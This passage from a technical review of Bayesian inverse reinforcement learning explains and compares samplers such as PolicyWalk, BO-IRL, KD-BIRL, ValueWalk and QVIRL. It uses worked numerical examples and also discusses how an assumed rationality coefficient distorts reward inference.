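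Their sampler also has a cooling schedule, a technique from simulated annealing. The usual form raises the posterior density to a power that grows during the run. This makes moves to lower density less and less likely to be accepted, so the walk explores at first and later settles on a peak. For example, a move to a quarter of the current density is accepted with probability 1/4 at power 1, 1/16 at power 2 and about one in a million at power 10.

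In simulations, How and Michini found substantially faster convergence, with solutions as good as those of the original method. *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) compares the samplers by how their 0–1 policy loss falls over the iterations. This loss counts wrong actions, so it doesn't show whether the samples represent the observer's uncertainty correctly.

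A program that focuses on relevant states by picking them more often still samples from the exact posterior, provided that every state has a fixed, nonzero chance of selection, because a move and its reverse are still equally likely to be proposed. If the program never changes the rewards of the other states, it samples from a different distribution, in which those rewards are known constants.

In the fork, suppose the rewards of the two branches, x and y, have independent uniform priors on [−1, 1], and the observer sees the agent take the first branch once, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. The probability that x is negative is then 26%, because the second branch may be even worse. If the program fixes y at 0 because the agent never visited the second branch, the probability falls to 7.7%. Ignoring the uncertainty about y makes the observer too confident that x is positive. A kernel wide enough to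 include both branches would avoid this error.

Cooling changes the sampler's target distribution. Once the power on the posterior exceeds 1, the samples are more concentrated than the posterior, and by the end of the run they all lie near one peak. The sampler is then searching for the MAP reward, and it is more likely than gradient ascent to escape a poor local peak.

Neither change reduces the computation in each planning run, since the demonstrator's Q-values may still depend on distant states. Michini's thesis therefore also approximates the likelihood, for example with real-time dynamic programming, which plans over a growing sample of states instead of all of them. The thesis also replaces the single reward function with a set of subgoals, each of which explains part of a demonstration. If the candidate subgoals form a fixed list, a program can plan for each of them once and reuse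 the result. In one experiment, a person carried a disabled quadrotor helicopter around a square. The program found four subgoals, one at each corner, and another quadrotor then flew the route using them as waypoints.

### Sampling a few feature weights

With feature-based rewards, as in Brown and Niekum's sampler, the walk only has to explore the space of weights. In *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) modelled the road network of Borlänge, Sweden, as an MDP with 20,199 states and 6 actions. Each state records the current road segment and the previous one. The reward is a weighted sum of four features, including travel time and the kind of turn. They fixed the weight for U-turns at −20 and inferred the other three. With 20 grid spacings across the range of each unknown, a walk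 like PolicyWalk needs about 1,200 steps for the three weights to cross their ranges once, compared with about 8 million steps if each state had its own reward.

Features also shrink the table that PolicyWalk uses to update its Q-values, because the program stores only the expected discounted total of each feature for every state and action. For the road network, the table holds about 485,000 numbers, compared with 2.4 billion when each state has its own reward. But when a proposal changes the optimal policy, the program still has to plan over all 20,199 states.

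The sampler draws from the exact posterior over the weights, but it excludes every reward function that the features cannot express. For example, suppose a driver prefers one of two equally fast roads for its scenery, and travel time is the only feature. Every weight gives the roads the same value, so no number of trips reveals the preference. If the scenic road is slightly slower, the observer will wrongly conclude that the driver likes longer trips. The posterior may be narrow and still wrong, since it measures uncertainty only within the chosen family of rewards.

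### Choosing which rewards to evaluate

Balakrishnan and colleagues kept the planning but tried to learn more from each run. Their method, BO-IRL, uses Bayesian optimisation, a general technique for minimising a function that is slow to evaluate. BO-IRL minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations, which is low for reward functions that explain them well.

The program first plans for a few reward functions and calculates their likelihoods. It then fits a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the likelihoods of untried reward functions and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Next it evaluates the reward function with the highest expected improvement in likelihood over the best one so far, which favours those with a high or very uncertain predicted likelihood. It then updates the Gaussian process with the result and chooses again.

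A standard Gaussian process assumes that nearby points have similar values and that distant points tell little about each other. This assumption works badly for rewards, because adding a constant to every reward moves the point without changing the behaviour. Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore describe each reward function by how strongly it favours the demonstrations over random behaviour. For a demonstrated trajectory τ, they generate M random trajectories τ′ with the same starting state and length, and calculate

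ρ(R) = exp(R(τ)) / [exp(R(τ)) + Σ exp(R(τ′))],

where R(τ) is the total discounted reward along τ. With several demonstrations, each reward function becomes a list of such numbers, and the Gaussian process measures distances between the lists. Calculating them needs no planning, because the program only adds up rewards along trajectories it has already stored.

Suppose the demonstration takes the first branch at the fork and the one random trajectory takes the second. For long trajectories, ρ = 1/(1 + exp(−9(x − y))). The reward pairs (x, y) = (0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0.4) both give 0.989, so they are the same input to the Gaussian process, and the likelihood is evaluated only once for both. Balakrishnan and colleagues proved that potential shaping also leaves ρ unchanged in the limit of infinitely long trajectories.

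They compared methods by the number of iterations each needed to find a reward function whose policy matched the demonstrator's performance.

| Task | Learned parameters | BO-IRL, success rate | BO-IRL, iterations | Bayesian IRL, success rate | Bayesian IRL, iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 gridworld | 3 | 70% | 16 | 80% | 630 |
| Road network | 3 | 100% | 2 | 80% | 98 |

The new distance measure accounted for part of the gain. With a standard measure, Bayesian optimisation needed 30 iterations in the gridworld and succeeded half the time.

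The comparison favours BO-IRL, because it searches for one good reward function, whereas a Markov chain has to visit reward functions in proportion to their probability. The Bayesian chain took 630 iterations on average, with a standard deviation of 737, so the average is also very uncertain. Balakrishnan and colleagues report that the chain assigned high probability only to rewards near the true one and missed other regions that were equally probable. With a uniform prior and the same likelihood, a converged chain would have visited those regions too, so the chain probably missed them because it mixed slowly, not because of a property of the Bayesian posterior.

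BO-IRL does not sample the posterior over reward functions. Its Gaussian process has a posterior, but that describes uncertainty about each reward function's likelihood, not about which reward function is true. A program could combine the predicted likelihoods with a prior, but an error of only 3 in a log-likelihood changes the probability by a factor of 20. The experiments had at most three learned parameters, and Balakrishnan and colleagues left larger reward spaces to future work.

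An experiment with a simulated robot arm revealed a further problem. The arm had to reach a target, and the reward function penalised it whenever the gripper was more than a certain distance away. Both the distance and the penalty were unknown. The program had to train policies by trial and error, so it trained three for each reward function and averaged the results. By iteration 11 it had found a small distance, which made the arm approach the target. By iteration 90 it had found a much larger distance that explained the demonstrations better, but the learned policies succeeded less often. A prior favouring small distances could have prevented this.

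### Solving reward functions in advance

Kernel density Bayesian IRL (*KD-BIRL*; Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) removes all planning from the sampling loop. It requires demonstrations from several training tasks whose reward functions are known. In medicine, for instance, a clinician may record the goal of each treatment in their notes. In a simulation, the observer can choose some reward functions, plan once for each and record the resulting behaviour.

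The program then estimates the likelihood from these examples. With m recorded steps (s_j, a_j) and their reward functions R_j, the estimate is

p̂(s, a | R) = Σ K((s, a), (s_j, a_j)) K′(R, R_j) / Σ K′(R, R_j), summing over j.

K measures the similarity between two steps, and K′ the similarity between two reward functions. An observed step is probable under a proposed reward function if agents with similar rewards took similar steps in the training data. Evaluating this formula requires no Q-values, and the observer does not have to choose β, since the training data show how demonstrators behave.

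The samples come from an approximate posterior. Mandyam and colleagues proved that the estimated likelihood converges to the true one as the training set grows and the reward functions in it cover the whole space. They also proved that the posterior then concentrates on the reward functions that predict the same behaviour as the true one. The true likelihood is the one the training demonstrators followed, not the 2007 softmax. It covers which states the demonstrator visits as well as the action chosen in each, so a demonstrator who differed only in starting state could mislead the observer.

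Coverage is difficult in many dimensions. The proof requires the number of training steps, m, to grow faster than h^(−p/2), where h is the bandwidth and p is the combined number of dimensions of a state, an action and a reward function. With 100 unknown rewards, halving the bandwidth therefore requires at least 10¹⁵ times as many training steps.

Using only a few training tasks also leaves most of the reward space uncovered. With Gaussian kernels, the formula depends on R only through its relative closeness to the training rewards. In a 2 × 2 gridworld, Mandyam and colleagues used training tasks with the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), while the true reward was (0, 0, 0, 1). The estimated likelihood then depends only on the difference between the first two rewards, so the demonstrations provide no information about the fourth. They report a posterior concentrated around the true rewards,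 but that concentration must come from something else, such as the prior or additional training data.

The same limit may explain their result in a 5 × 5 gridworld. The posterior mean correctly put the highest reward in the goal corner but was wrong in several other squares, which they attribute to the difficulty of learning 25 separate rewards. There were only three training tasks, whose rewards can provide information about at most two directions in the 25-dimensional space.

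Mandyam and colleagues used feature weights for larger problems. In a 10 × 10 gridworld, they used each square's coordinates as its two features, which reduced 100 unknown rewards to two weights. Such a reward rises or falls steadily across the grid, so it can represent a goal in a corner but not one in the middle.

Their most demanding test was a simulation of sepsis treatment with 46 measurements per patient. A neural network compressed the measurements and the treatment into three features, and the observer had four training tasks. Across four sets of true weights, reward functions from the kernel method's posterior led to consistently lower policy loss than those from a variational method, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimisation. The advantage was clearest with fewer than 1,000 demonstrated steps. The variational method did not make good use of the training rewards,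 even when given a prior based on them. They did not run the 2007 sampler because it would have taken too much computing time, so the test does not show how close the kernel method came to the exact posterior.

### What replaced these methods

In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues sampled Q-values instead of rewards, since calculating rewards from Q-values takes far less computation than planning. Sampling the full posterior therefore no longer requires a history of value functions or a library of solved tasks. If an approximation is acceptable, variational methods can now handle larger problems, including the Atari games in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Feature weights remain useful, especially when people compare pairs of trajectories instead of demonstrating a task, because calculating the likelihood of such a preference requires no planning.

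## ValueWalk, 2024: sampling Q-values instead of rewards

ValueWalk, the sampler that Bajgar and colleagues introduced in 2024, proposes Q-values and calculates the reward function from them. This takes one Bellman step, while the usual method of calculating Q-values from a proposed reward function takes a planning run.

### From Q-values back to rewards

The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation

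Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′), summing over s′ and taking the maximum over a′.

If R is known and Q is not, the unknown appears on both sides and inside a maximum, so a planner has to approach the answer step by step. If Q is known, the program only has to subtract:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ T(s, a, s′) max Q(s′, a′).

For all states and actions at once, this is R = (I − γP)Q. Each row of P gives, for one state-action pair, the probability of each next state, paired with the best action there. The reward may depend on the action as well as the state, so R and Q have the same number of entries. Every table of numbers is then the optimal Q-function of exactly one reward function, so the program can propose any Q-values.

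The subtraction takes about as much work as one sweep of value iteration, whereas planning takes dozens or hundreds of sweeps.

For each proposal, ValueWalk does the following:

1. Propose a table of Q-values.
2. Find the best action in each state and calculate R = (I − γP)Q.
3. Evaluate the reward prior at R, with a correction for the change of variables.
4. Evaluate the softmax likelihood directly from the Q-values.
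5. Multiply the two, and use the result to accept or reject Q and R together.

At the fork, γ = 0.9 and β = 1, and the observer has seen the agent take the first branch once. Suppose the program proposes Q-values of 4.5 and 0 for the two branches, and 5 and 0 for staying in the absorbing states they lead to. The reward in the first absorbing state is then 5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.5. The reward for taking the first branch is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and the other two rewards are also 0. These rewards match the earlier case x = 0.5, and the likelihood is 0.989.

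Next, the program raises the Q-value of the first branch to 5 and leaves the other Q-values unchanged. The likelihood rises slightly, to 0.993, but choosing the first branch now has a reward of 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. If every reward has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prior density is multiplied by 0.88. A simple Metropolis rule would accept the move with probability 0.89, which the program can calculate without planning for either reward function.

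If the reward depends on the state alone, the two actions at the fork can't have different rewards, so most tables of Q-values don't correspond to any such reward. In that case, Bajgar and colleagues sample one value V(s) per state instead. With values of 4.5 for the fork and 5 and 0 for the absorbing states, the fork's reward is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and the first absorbing state again has a reward of 0.5.

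AVRIL, a variational method that Chan and van der Schaar published in 2021, also learns a Q-function and ties the rewards to it. Unlike ValueWalk, which samples many Q-functions, AVRIL learns only one, so it has no measure of uncertainty about the Q-values.

Sampling Q-values instead of rewards also helps when the transition probabilities are unknown. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis identified planning in an uncertain environment as the obstacle in 2011. An extension of ValueWalk proposes transition probabilities along with the Q-values, uses them in the Bellman step, and includes the recorded transitions in the likelihood.

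### The determinant

The observer states the prior as a density over rewards, but ValueWalk samples Q-values, and rescaling a variable changes its density. In an absorbing state with reward x, the Q-value is 10x. If x has a uniform prior on [−1, 1], with density 0.5, the Q-value is uniform on [−10, 10], with density 0.05. The second density is 0.1 times the first because the reward changes by 0.1 for each unit change in the Q-value.

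With many Q-values, the corresponding factor is a determinant, which measures how much a small volume shrinks or grows when the program converts Q-values into rewards. As long as the best action in every state stays the same, P is constant and the conversion is linear. The prior density of Q is therefore

p_Q(Q) = p_R((I − γP)Q) × det(I − γP).

The determinant is always positive because each row of P is a probability distribution and γ is below 1. At the fork, no action leads back to the fork, so the determinant is 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 whichever branch is better, and it cancels in every comparison.

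In general the determinant depends on the policy. An example is the two-state world from the background section, where the agent can stay or move, with rewards that depend on the action as well as the state.

| Best actions | det(I − γP) at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Stay in both states | 0.01 |
| Stay in one, move from the other | 0.10 |
| Move from both states | 0.19 |

Leaving out the determinant would give reward functions that favour staying in both states 19 times too much weight relative to those that favour moving from both. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving it out made no significant difference to their samples. That may hold when the demonstrations already determine most of the policy, but the small example shows that it isn't guaranteed.

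Calculating the determinant of a large matrix takes about as long as evaluating a policy by solving its equations, and much longer than the Bellman step. The program can store the determinant and reuse it until the best action changes in some state, much as PolicyWalk reuses its policy.

Storing det(I − γP) is exact only if P uses the single best action in each next state. In their experiments, Bajgar and colleagues replaced the best action with a softmax average over actions to make the calculation smooth. P then changes slightly with every change in Q, so det(I − γP), which is derived for a fixed P, is no longer quite the right factor.

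The ValueWalk paper proves that the sequence of rewards from the exact version of the algorithm satisfies detailed balance for the reward posterior. The rewards are therefore valid samples from that posterior if the walk can reach every region.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

PolicyWalk changes one reward by one grid step at a time, so it moves in a random walk. ValueWalk instead uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which uses the gradient of the posterior to guide its moves. Physicists introduced HMC in 1987 to simulate quarks. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck sliding over a surface of varying height.

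The puck's position z is the list of unknowns, here the Q-values. The height of the landscape is U(z), minus the logarithm of the posterior density, so probable points lie in the valleys. The program also gives the puck a momentum m, with one component for each unknown. The total energy is

H(z, m) = U(z) + |m|²/2.

Each iteration has three stages:

1. Draw a new momentum at random from a Gaussian distribution.
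2. Simulate the puck's motion for L steps of size ε.
3. Accept the final position with probability min{1, exp(H_before − H_after)}. Otherwise stay at the starting position.

A frictionless puck keeps its total energy, so if the simulation were exact, the program would accept every proposal. In practice, the program approximates the motion with the leapfrog method. Each leapfrog step changes the momentum by −ε/2 times the slope of U, moves the position by ε times the new momentum, and then changes the momentum again by −ε/2 times the slope at the new position. These updates preserve volume, so the acceptance rule needs no determinant for the motion itself.

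Suppose there is one unknown, whose posterior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The puck starts at 0 with momentum 1, and ε = 0.3. After five leapfrog steps it is at 1.01, about one standard deviation away. The energy has risen only from 0.500 to 0.511, so the program accepts the move with probability 0.99. Neal shows that Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate the same motion, sends the puck off to infinity.

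HMC works badly if L, the number of steps, is too small or too large. With too few steps, it moves like a random walk. With too many, the puck turns back towards its starting point, as it does in the example after its momentum reverses on the sixth step.

*The No-U-Turn Sampler* (Hoffman and Gelman, 2011) removed the need to choose L by testing whether the momentum still points away from the starting position. Stopping at the first U-turn would break detailed balance, because the same rule might not stop the reverse path at the same place. The sampler therefore extends the path in both directions, choosing forwards or backwards at random and doubling the number of steps each time. It stops when any balanced section of the path starts to double back, then picks the next sample from the suitable points on the path. It also tunes the step size ε during an initial warm-up.

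According to Hoffman and Gelman, the computation per independent sample grows roughly as D^(5/4) for HMC and as D² for a random walk, where D is the number of unknowns. Going from 9 unknowns to 144 multiplies this computation by 32 for HMC and by 256 for a random walk. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) notes that the no-U-turn sampler is now the default in most Bayesian modelling libraries.

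According to the same review, HMC still struggles to jump between separate peaks. In the junction example, the density between the posterior's two peaks falls to 6% or less of its peak height. A puck starting at the top of one peak needs a kinetic energy of at least ln(1/0.06) ≈ 2.8 to reach the other. With two unknown rewards, at most 6% of momentum draws provide that much energy. If the density between the peaks fell to a millionth of its peak height, at most one draw in a million would be enough.

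### Why the slope is easy to calculate

Every leapfrog step needs the gradient of the log-posterior. When the sampler draws rewards, this gradient depends on how Q* changes with the rewards, so the program needs the optimal policy at every point on the path. One proposal with ten leapfrog steps can require ten planning runs.

When the program samples Q-values, the likelihood is an explicit function of the values it proposes. After one observed choice, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to the chosen action's Q-value is β(1 − p), where p is that action's softmax probability. For any other action, with probability p′, the slope is −βp′. At the fork with Q-values of 4.5 and 0, the slopes are 0.011 and −0.011. The prior adds its slope at R, multiplied by the transpose of I − γP. Standard software computes these slopes automatically, in about the time it takes to evaluate the posterior.

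The determinant complicates sampling slightly because it jumps at the borders between regions where different policies are best. Inside each region it is constant, so it adds nothing to the slope. In the two-state world, it falls from 0.10 to 0.01 when staying becomes the best action in both states. The puck's simulated motion depends only on the slope, so it doesn't account for this jump, and the energy rises by ln 10 ≈ 2.3. The acceptance rule corrects for the rise by rejecting most such moves, which keeps the samples correct but makes the sampler less efficient near the borders.

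### The gridworld test

Bajgar and colleagues first checked whether ValueWalk and PolicyWalk give the same answer. They used a 3 × 3 grid with a reward of 10 at the goal in the top right corner, where the task ended, and a reward of −30 at a hazard next to it. The observer had 50 demonstrated steps and a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 10 for each square's reward.

ValueWalk drew 1,000 samples after 100 warm-up steps. PolicyWalk drew a million, because its successive samples are much more correlated. A standard statistical test found no significant difference between the two sets of samples for any of the nine rewards. With 1,000 samples, this test can miss differences of up to about 4 percentage points in the cumulative probabilities, and it compares one reward at a time. The agreement is still good evidence that both programs sampled nearly the same posterior.

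A single estimate could not convey the shape of the posterior. The goal's reward could be positive or mildly negative, because an agent may try to end a task either to collect a reward or to escape squares with negative rewards. But in the samples where the goal's reward was negative, other squares had negative rewards too. The hazard's reward was strongly skewed towards negative values, and in almost every sample it was lower than the rewards of the two squares below it.

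To measure speed, they also ran the samplers on grids of 6 × 6 and 12 × 12 squares. They added a third sampler, PolicyWalk-HMC, which uses Hamiltonian proposals but still samples rewards and has to plan. Comparing it with the other two shows how much of the gain comes from better proposals and how much from avoiding planning. The table shows how many seconds each sampler needed per effective sample.

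| Sampler | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk-HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Hamiltonian proposals hardly helped with 9 states, where most of the gain came from avoiding planning. With 144 states, they made the sampler 13 times as fast, and sampling Q-values instead of rewards sped it up by a further factor of 24. At these rates, 1,000 effective samples would take PolicyWalk almost three days, PolicyWalk-HMC about five hours and ValueWalk 13 minutes.

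ValueWalk's running time hardly changed between 36 and 144 states, although the number of unknowns quadrupled, probably because most of that time went to fixed software overheads. The figures therefore don't show how long ValueWalk would take with thousands of states, where matrix operations would start to take up most of the time.

### Continuous states

A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program can't store a separate Q-value for each state. Bajgar and colleagues instead represent the Q-function by a small neural network and sample the network's weights. The likelihood requires only the Q-values at the demonstrated steps, which the network computes. For the prior, the program calculates the reward at a chosen set of steps with the same subtraction as before, then calculates how probable these rewards are under a Gaussian process, in which similar states tend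 to have similar rewards. The printed listing of this version leaves out γ, although the equation in the text includes it.

The subtraction needs the average value of the next state. With a simulator, the program can draw several possible next states and average their values. If it has only recorded data, it uses the one next state that followed. Bajgar and colleagues call this a crude approximation, but they used it in their continuous experiments because AVRIL does the same.

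Suppose an action gives no reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 4 or a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, its Q-value is 1.8. If the recorded next state is the one worth 4, the program calculates a reward of 1.8 − 3.6 = −1.8, and if it is the one worth 0, a reward of 1.8. Both differ from the true reward of 0 because the program uses the value of the recorded next state instead of the average over both possible states. The estimate is exact when each action has only one possible outcome, as in two of the three control tasks below.

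This version also has no determinant correction, because the program evaluates the reward at a set of steps whose number need not match the number of network weights. When the two numbers differ, the matrix of derivatives of the rewards with respect to the weights is not square, so it has no determinant. Without a correction, the prior that the program actually uses depends on how the network represents the Q-function.

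A one-dimensional example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a program represents the Q-value of an absorbing state as θ³ and samples θ. The reward is then x = 0.1θ³. The observer wants a uniform prior for x on [−1, 1], under which x lies within 0.1 of zero with probability 10%. Without the correction, the program samples θ uniformly, and that probability rises to 46%. For a neural network, the direction and size of such a distortion are hard to predict. The determinant made little difference in finite worlds, but there the conversion between Q-values and rewards is linear in each region, so that finding may not hold for networks.

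Continuous actions cause a further difficulty, because the softmax denominator becomes an integral over all actions. Evenly spaced samples can approximate this integral when an action is one or two numbers, but for a robot arm with six joints, ten settings per joint would give a million combinations.

### Three control tasks

Bajgar and colleagues tested the continuous version on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). It had between 1 and 15 demonstrated trajectories to learn from and no access to the simulator. It then acted according to the median of the sampled Q-values. They compared it with AVRIL and with two methods that imitate the demonstrator's actions without inferring a reward.

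With 15 trajectories, both ValueWalk and AVRIL came close to the demonstrator's performance, but ValueWalk needed fewer trajectories to do so. With more data, ValueWalk also predicted the demonstrator's actions in 100 held-out trajectories more accurately and with more certainty. AVRIL's predictions tended to become less certain with more data, and improved consistently only in LunarLander. With a single LunarLander trajectory, AVRIL gave the demonstrator's actions an average log-probability of about −10, which corresponds to a probability of 0.00005, compared with 0.25 for guessing at random among the four actions.

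These results support averaging over many Q-functions when demonstrations are scarce. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy of the inferred rewards, because the tests measured only actions and, without the determinant, the samples did not come from the exact posterior.

ValueWalk took between 2 and 19 hours per run, with 5,000 samples for CartPole and Acrobot and 10,000 for LunarLander, while AVRIL took 1 to 5 minutes. ValueWalk was this slow even with small networks. The one for LunarLander had two layers of 24 units, or about 900 weights, and a modern image-processing network has thousands of times as many. Once trained, the learner chose each action in less than a millisecond, so only the training was slow.

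### A reference for faster methods

Bajgar and colleagues suggested that slow but accurate sampling could help researchers develop faster methods by showing how far an approximation is from the true posterior. Two years later, Bajgar and a partly different group used ValueWalk this way in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced QVIRL, which fits a Gaussian distribution to the Q-values by optimisation, and compared QVIRL and AVRIL with 5,000 ValueWalk samples in each of 100 random gridworlds.

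| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Log-density of the true reward | Distance from ValueWalk's rewards | Difference from ValueWalk's predicted actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | −2.43 | 0 | 0 |
| QVIRL | 90% | −2.44 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −7.57 | 1.70 | 0.25 |

The distance from ValueWalk's rewards is the average amount by which probability must move to turn one distribution of a square's reward into the other. For scale, the prior's standard deviation was 3. The last column is the total variation distance, which is 0 if two methods give every action the same probability and 1 if no action has positive probability under both.

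The first column checks ValueWalk itself. The true rewards came from the prior and the simulated demonstrator followed the assumed softmax, so intervals from the exact posterior would contain the true reward 90% of the time. ValueWalk's intervals contained it 88.8% of the time, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. They were slightly too narrow, perhaps because the number of samples was finite.

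An observer who learned nothing and reported the prior would also be right 90% of the time, so QVIRL's 90.1% doesn't show that it is more accurate than ValueWalk. The other columns are needed to tell a good posterior from an uninformative one. The differences in those columns are modest, because the demonstrations revealed little about most squares. The prior alone would have a log-density of about −2.52 per square, only slightly worse than ValueWalk's −2.43.

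AVRIL's failure is much clearer. Its 90% intervals missed the true reward almost half the time, even though the researchers had tuned its main setting to match ValueWalk as closely as possible on ten other gridworlds. AVRIL ties the rewards to a single Q-function, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which Q-function is right. The setting controls how tight this tie is. The 2026 paper also tests AVRIL on a nine-square grid with a goal worth 100 and a prior standard deviation of 66 for each square's reward. With the setting at 0.2, AVRIL gave standard deviations below 0.2 in five squares where ValueWalk's samples had standard deviations between 40 and 64. At 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty fell to zero, and at 0.1, AVRIL returned the prior almost unchanged. Its action predictions, however, were only a little further from ValueWalk's than QVIRL's were.

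Posterior samples can also show where an approximation goes wrong. A simpler version of QVIRL replaces the value of the next state with the value of the action that looks best on average. Applying this shortcut to ValueWalk's samples isolated its effect on the rewards. In a nine-square grid, the rewards changed in only two squares, where the best next action was uncertain.

Researchers accept the approximation's errors because it is fast. In the 2026 experiments, each training run outside the Atari games took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. At ValueWalk's 2024 rates, drawing 5,000 effective samples for a grid of 64 squares would take about an hour. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from screen images, a scale that no Markov chain for this problem has reached. Training took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders.

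### An engine for active learning

Sampling also remains practical when the world is small and the uncertainty estimates need to be accurate. In active learning, a program uses the posterior to decide where the next demonstration should start, receives the demonstration and updates the posterior. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes experiments with 150 such rounds in grids of up to 100 squares. The researchers also tried a variational method but found its uncertainty estimates too unreliable for choosing demonstrations.

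They used the no-U-turn sampler and started a new chain in every round. Each round took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes on a single processor thread, almost all of it for sampling. At 5 minutes per round, a full run takes more than 12 hours. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2024) had used shorter chains in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. After 100 warm-up steps they drew 200 samples and generally kept 50, which took about 20 seconds per round. Fifty independent samples estimate a posterior mean to within about 14% of the posterior's standard deviation, but they are too few to estimate the probability of rare outcomes well, since an event with a probability of 2% would appear in only one of them on average.

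Both studies used ValueWalk only where every square had its own unknown reward. For a 6 × 6 grid in which the squares shared three unknown rewards, they used PolicyWalk. Bajgar and colleagues report that ValueWalk was unsuitable there, and the fork example suggests why. Suppose the observer knows that the fork itself gives no reward. If the program raises the value of the first absorbing state from 5 to 6 and leaves the fork's value at 4.5, the fork's reward becomes 4.5 − 0.9 × 6 = −0.9 instead of zero. To keep it at zero, the program would have to change both values in exactly the right proportion. With 36 squares and only three unknown rewards, almost every set of proposed values violates at least one such constraint. PolicyWalk avoids this problem because it proposes the three rewards directly and plans for each proposal.

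## What the rationality coefficient does when it is wrong or unknown

In a simulation, researchers can give the inference program the demonstrator's true β. The main experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* did this, with a β of 2 in the gridworlds, 3 in the lunar landing task and 5 in highway driving. Nobody knows a real person's β, so an observer has to assume or infer it.

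A wrong β can be harmless because the likelihood depends only on the product of β and the rewards. An observer who assumes a tenth of the true β can compensate by inferring rewards ten times too large, which have the same optimal policies. The inference becomes distorted when the prior rules out rewards of that size.

### How the prior turns a wrong β into a wrong answer

At the fork, the first branch gives x per step and the second gives 0. With γ = 0.9, one observed choice of the first branch has likelihood 1/(1 + exp(−9βx)). The table shows what an observer with a uniform prior on [−1, 1] concludes from that choice.

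| Assumed β | Posterior mean of x | Probability that x is negative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 39% |
| 1 | 0.48 | 7.7% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.8% |

If an observer who assumes β = 0.1 also widens the prior to [−10, 10], the mean becomes 4.8 and the probability of a negative x returns to 7.7%. This is the posterior for β = 1 with the rewards scaled up tenfold. The narrower prior excludes most of those larger rewards, so the observation hardly changes the observer's beliefs.

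Mistakes in the record reverse the direction of the error. If the agent takes the first branch eight times out of ten, the posterior mean of x is 0.018 at β = 10, 0.18 at β = 1 and 0.55 at β = 0.1. The frequency of mistakes now determines βx, so a lower β requires a larger x. At β = 0.1 the mean would be 1.8 if the prior allowed values above 1.

In all these cases with β above 0, the mean is positive, so a planner would take the first branch whatever the value of β. With a lopsided prior, β can change the policy too. Suppose the prior is uniform between −1 and 0.5, so that the observer initially expects the first branch to be bad. After one observed choice of that branch, the mean is 0.21 at β = 1 and −0.16 at β = 0.1, so the observer would follow the demonstrator at β = 1 but not at β = 0.1.

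In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) bound the loss from assuming the wrong β when the demonstrator earns a bonus for keeping its choices random. The observer learns the true rewards multiplied by the ratio of the true β to the assumed one, provided that the assumed limit on the size of the rewards permits this. If these rescaled rewards are close enough to the true ones, the loss is at most proportional to the square of the relative error in β. More demonstrations do not reduce this bound. The loss arises because the learner earns the bonus too, so the size of the rewards affects its best policy.

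### The two extremes

At β = 0, every action has the same probability under every reward function. The demonstrations then carry no information, and the posterior equals the prior.

As β grows without limit, only the best actions keep a positive probability. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that each choice then becomes a constraint that the chosen option's reward is at least as high as every alternative's. These are the inequalities of Ng and Russell, and a single mistaken choice can contradict them. In the record with eight choices of the first branch and two of the second, the eight require x ≥ 0 and the two require x ≤ 0. Only x = 0 satisfies both, so the observer concludes that the agent doesn't care which branch it takes. If the observer also knows that the branches differ in value, no reward function satisfies all the constraints.

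A high but finite β has nearly the same effect. If x is really 0.5 and the agent slips once, that slip has a probability under the true reward of 0.011 at β = 1, about 0.0001 at β = 2 and about one in 700,000 at β = 3. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that after any suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

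### Why too high is usually worse than too low

Suppose x = 0.5 and the demonstrator is unreliable, with β = 0.1, so it takes the worthless branch 39% of the time. If the observer sees a single choice and it is one of these mistakes, assuming β = 10 makes the observer 99% certain that x is negative, while assuming the correct value of 0.1 makes it 61% certain. Now suppose the demonstrator is reliable, with β = 10, and the observer assumes 0.1. The demonstrator almost always takes the better branch, and after one such choice the observer is 61% certain that x is positive, so it learns slowly but draws the right conclusion.

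Ghosal and colleagues make a similar argument, but one of their supporting proofs fails. They state that if the demonstrator is optimal, the true reward function has the highest possible likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. At the fork, if the true x is 0.5, an optimal demonstrator always takes the first branch, but x = 1 gives that choice a higher likelihood at every β above 0. They prove that the demonstrator's choice is the best one under the true reward, but this does not imply that the true reward is the best explanation of the choice. A weaker statement does hold at the fork, where any positive x gives this choice a higher likelihood than −x does at every β above 0.

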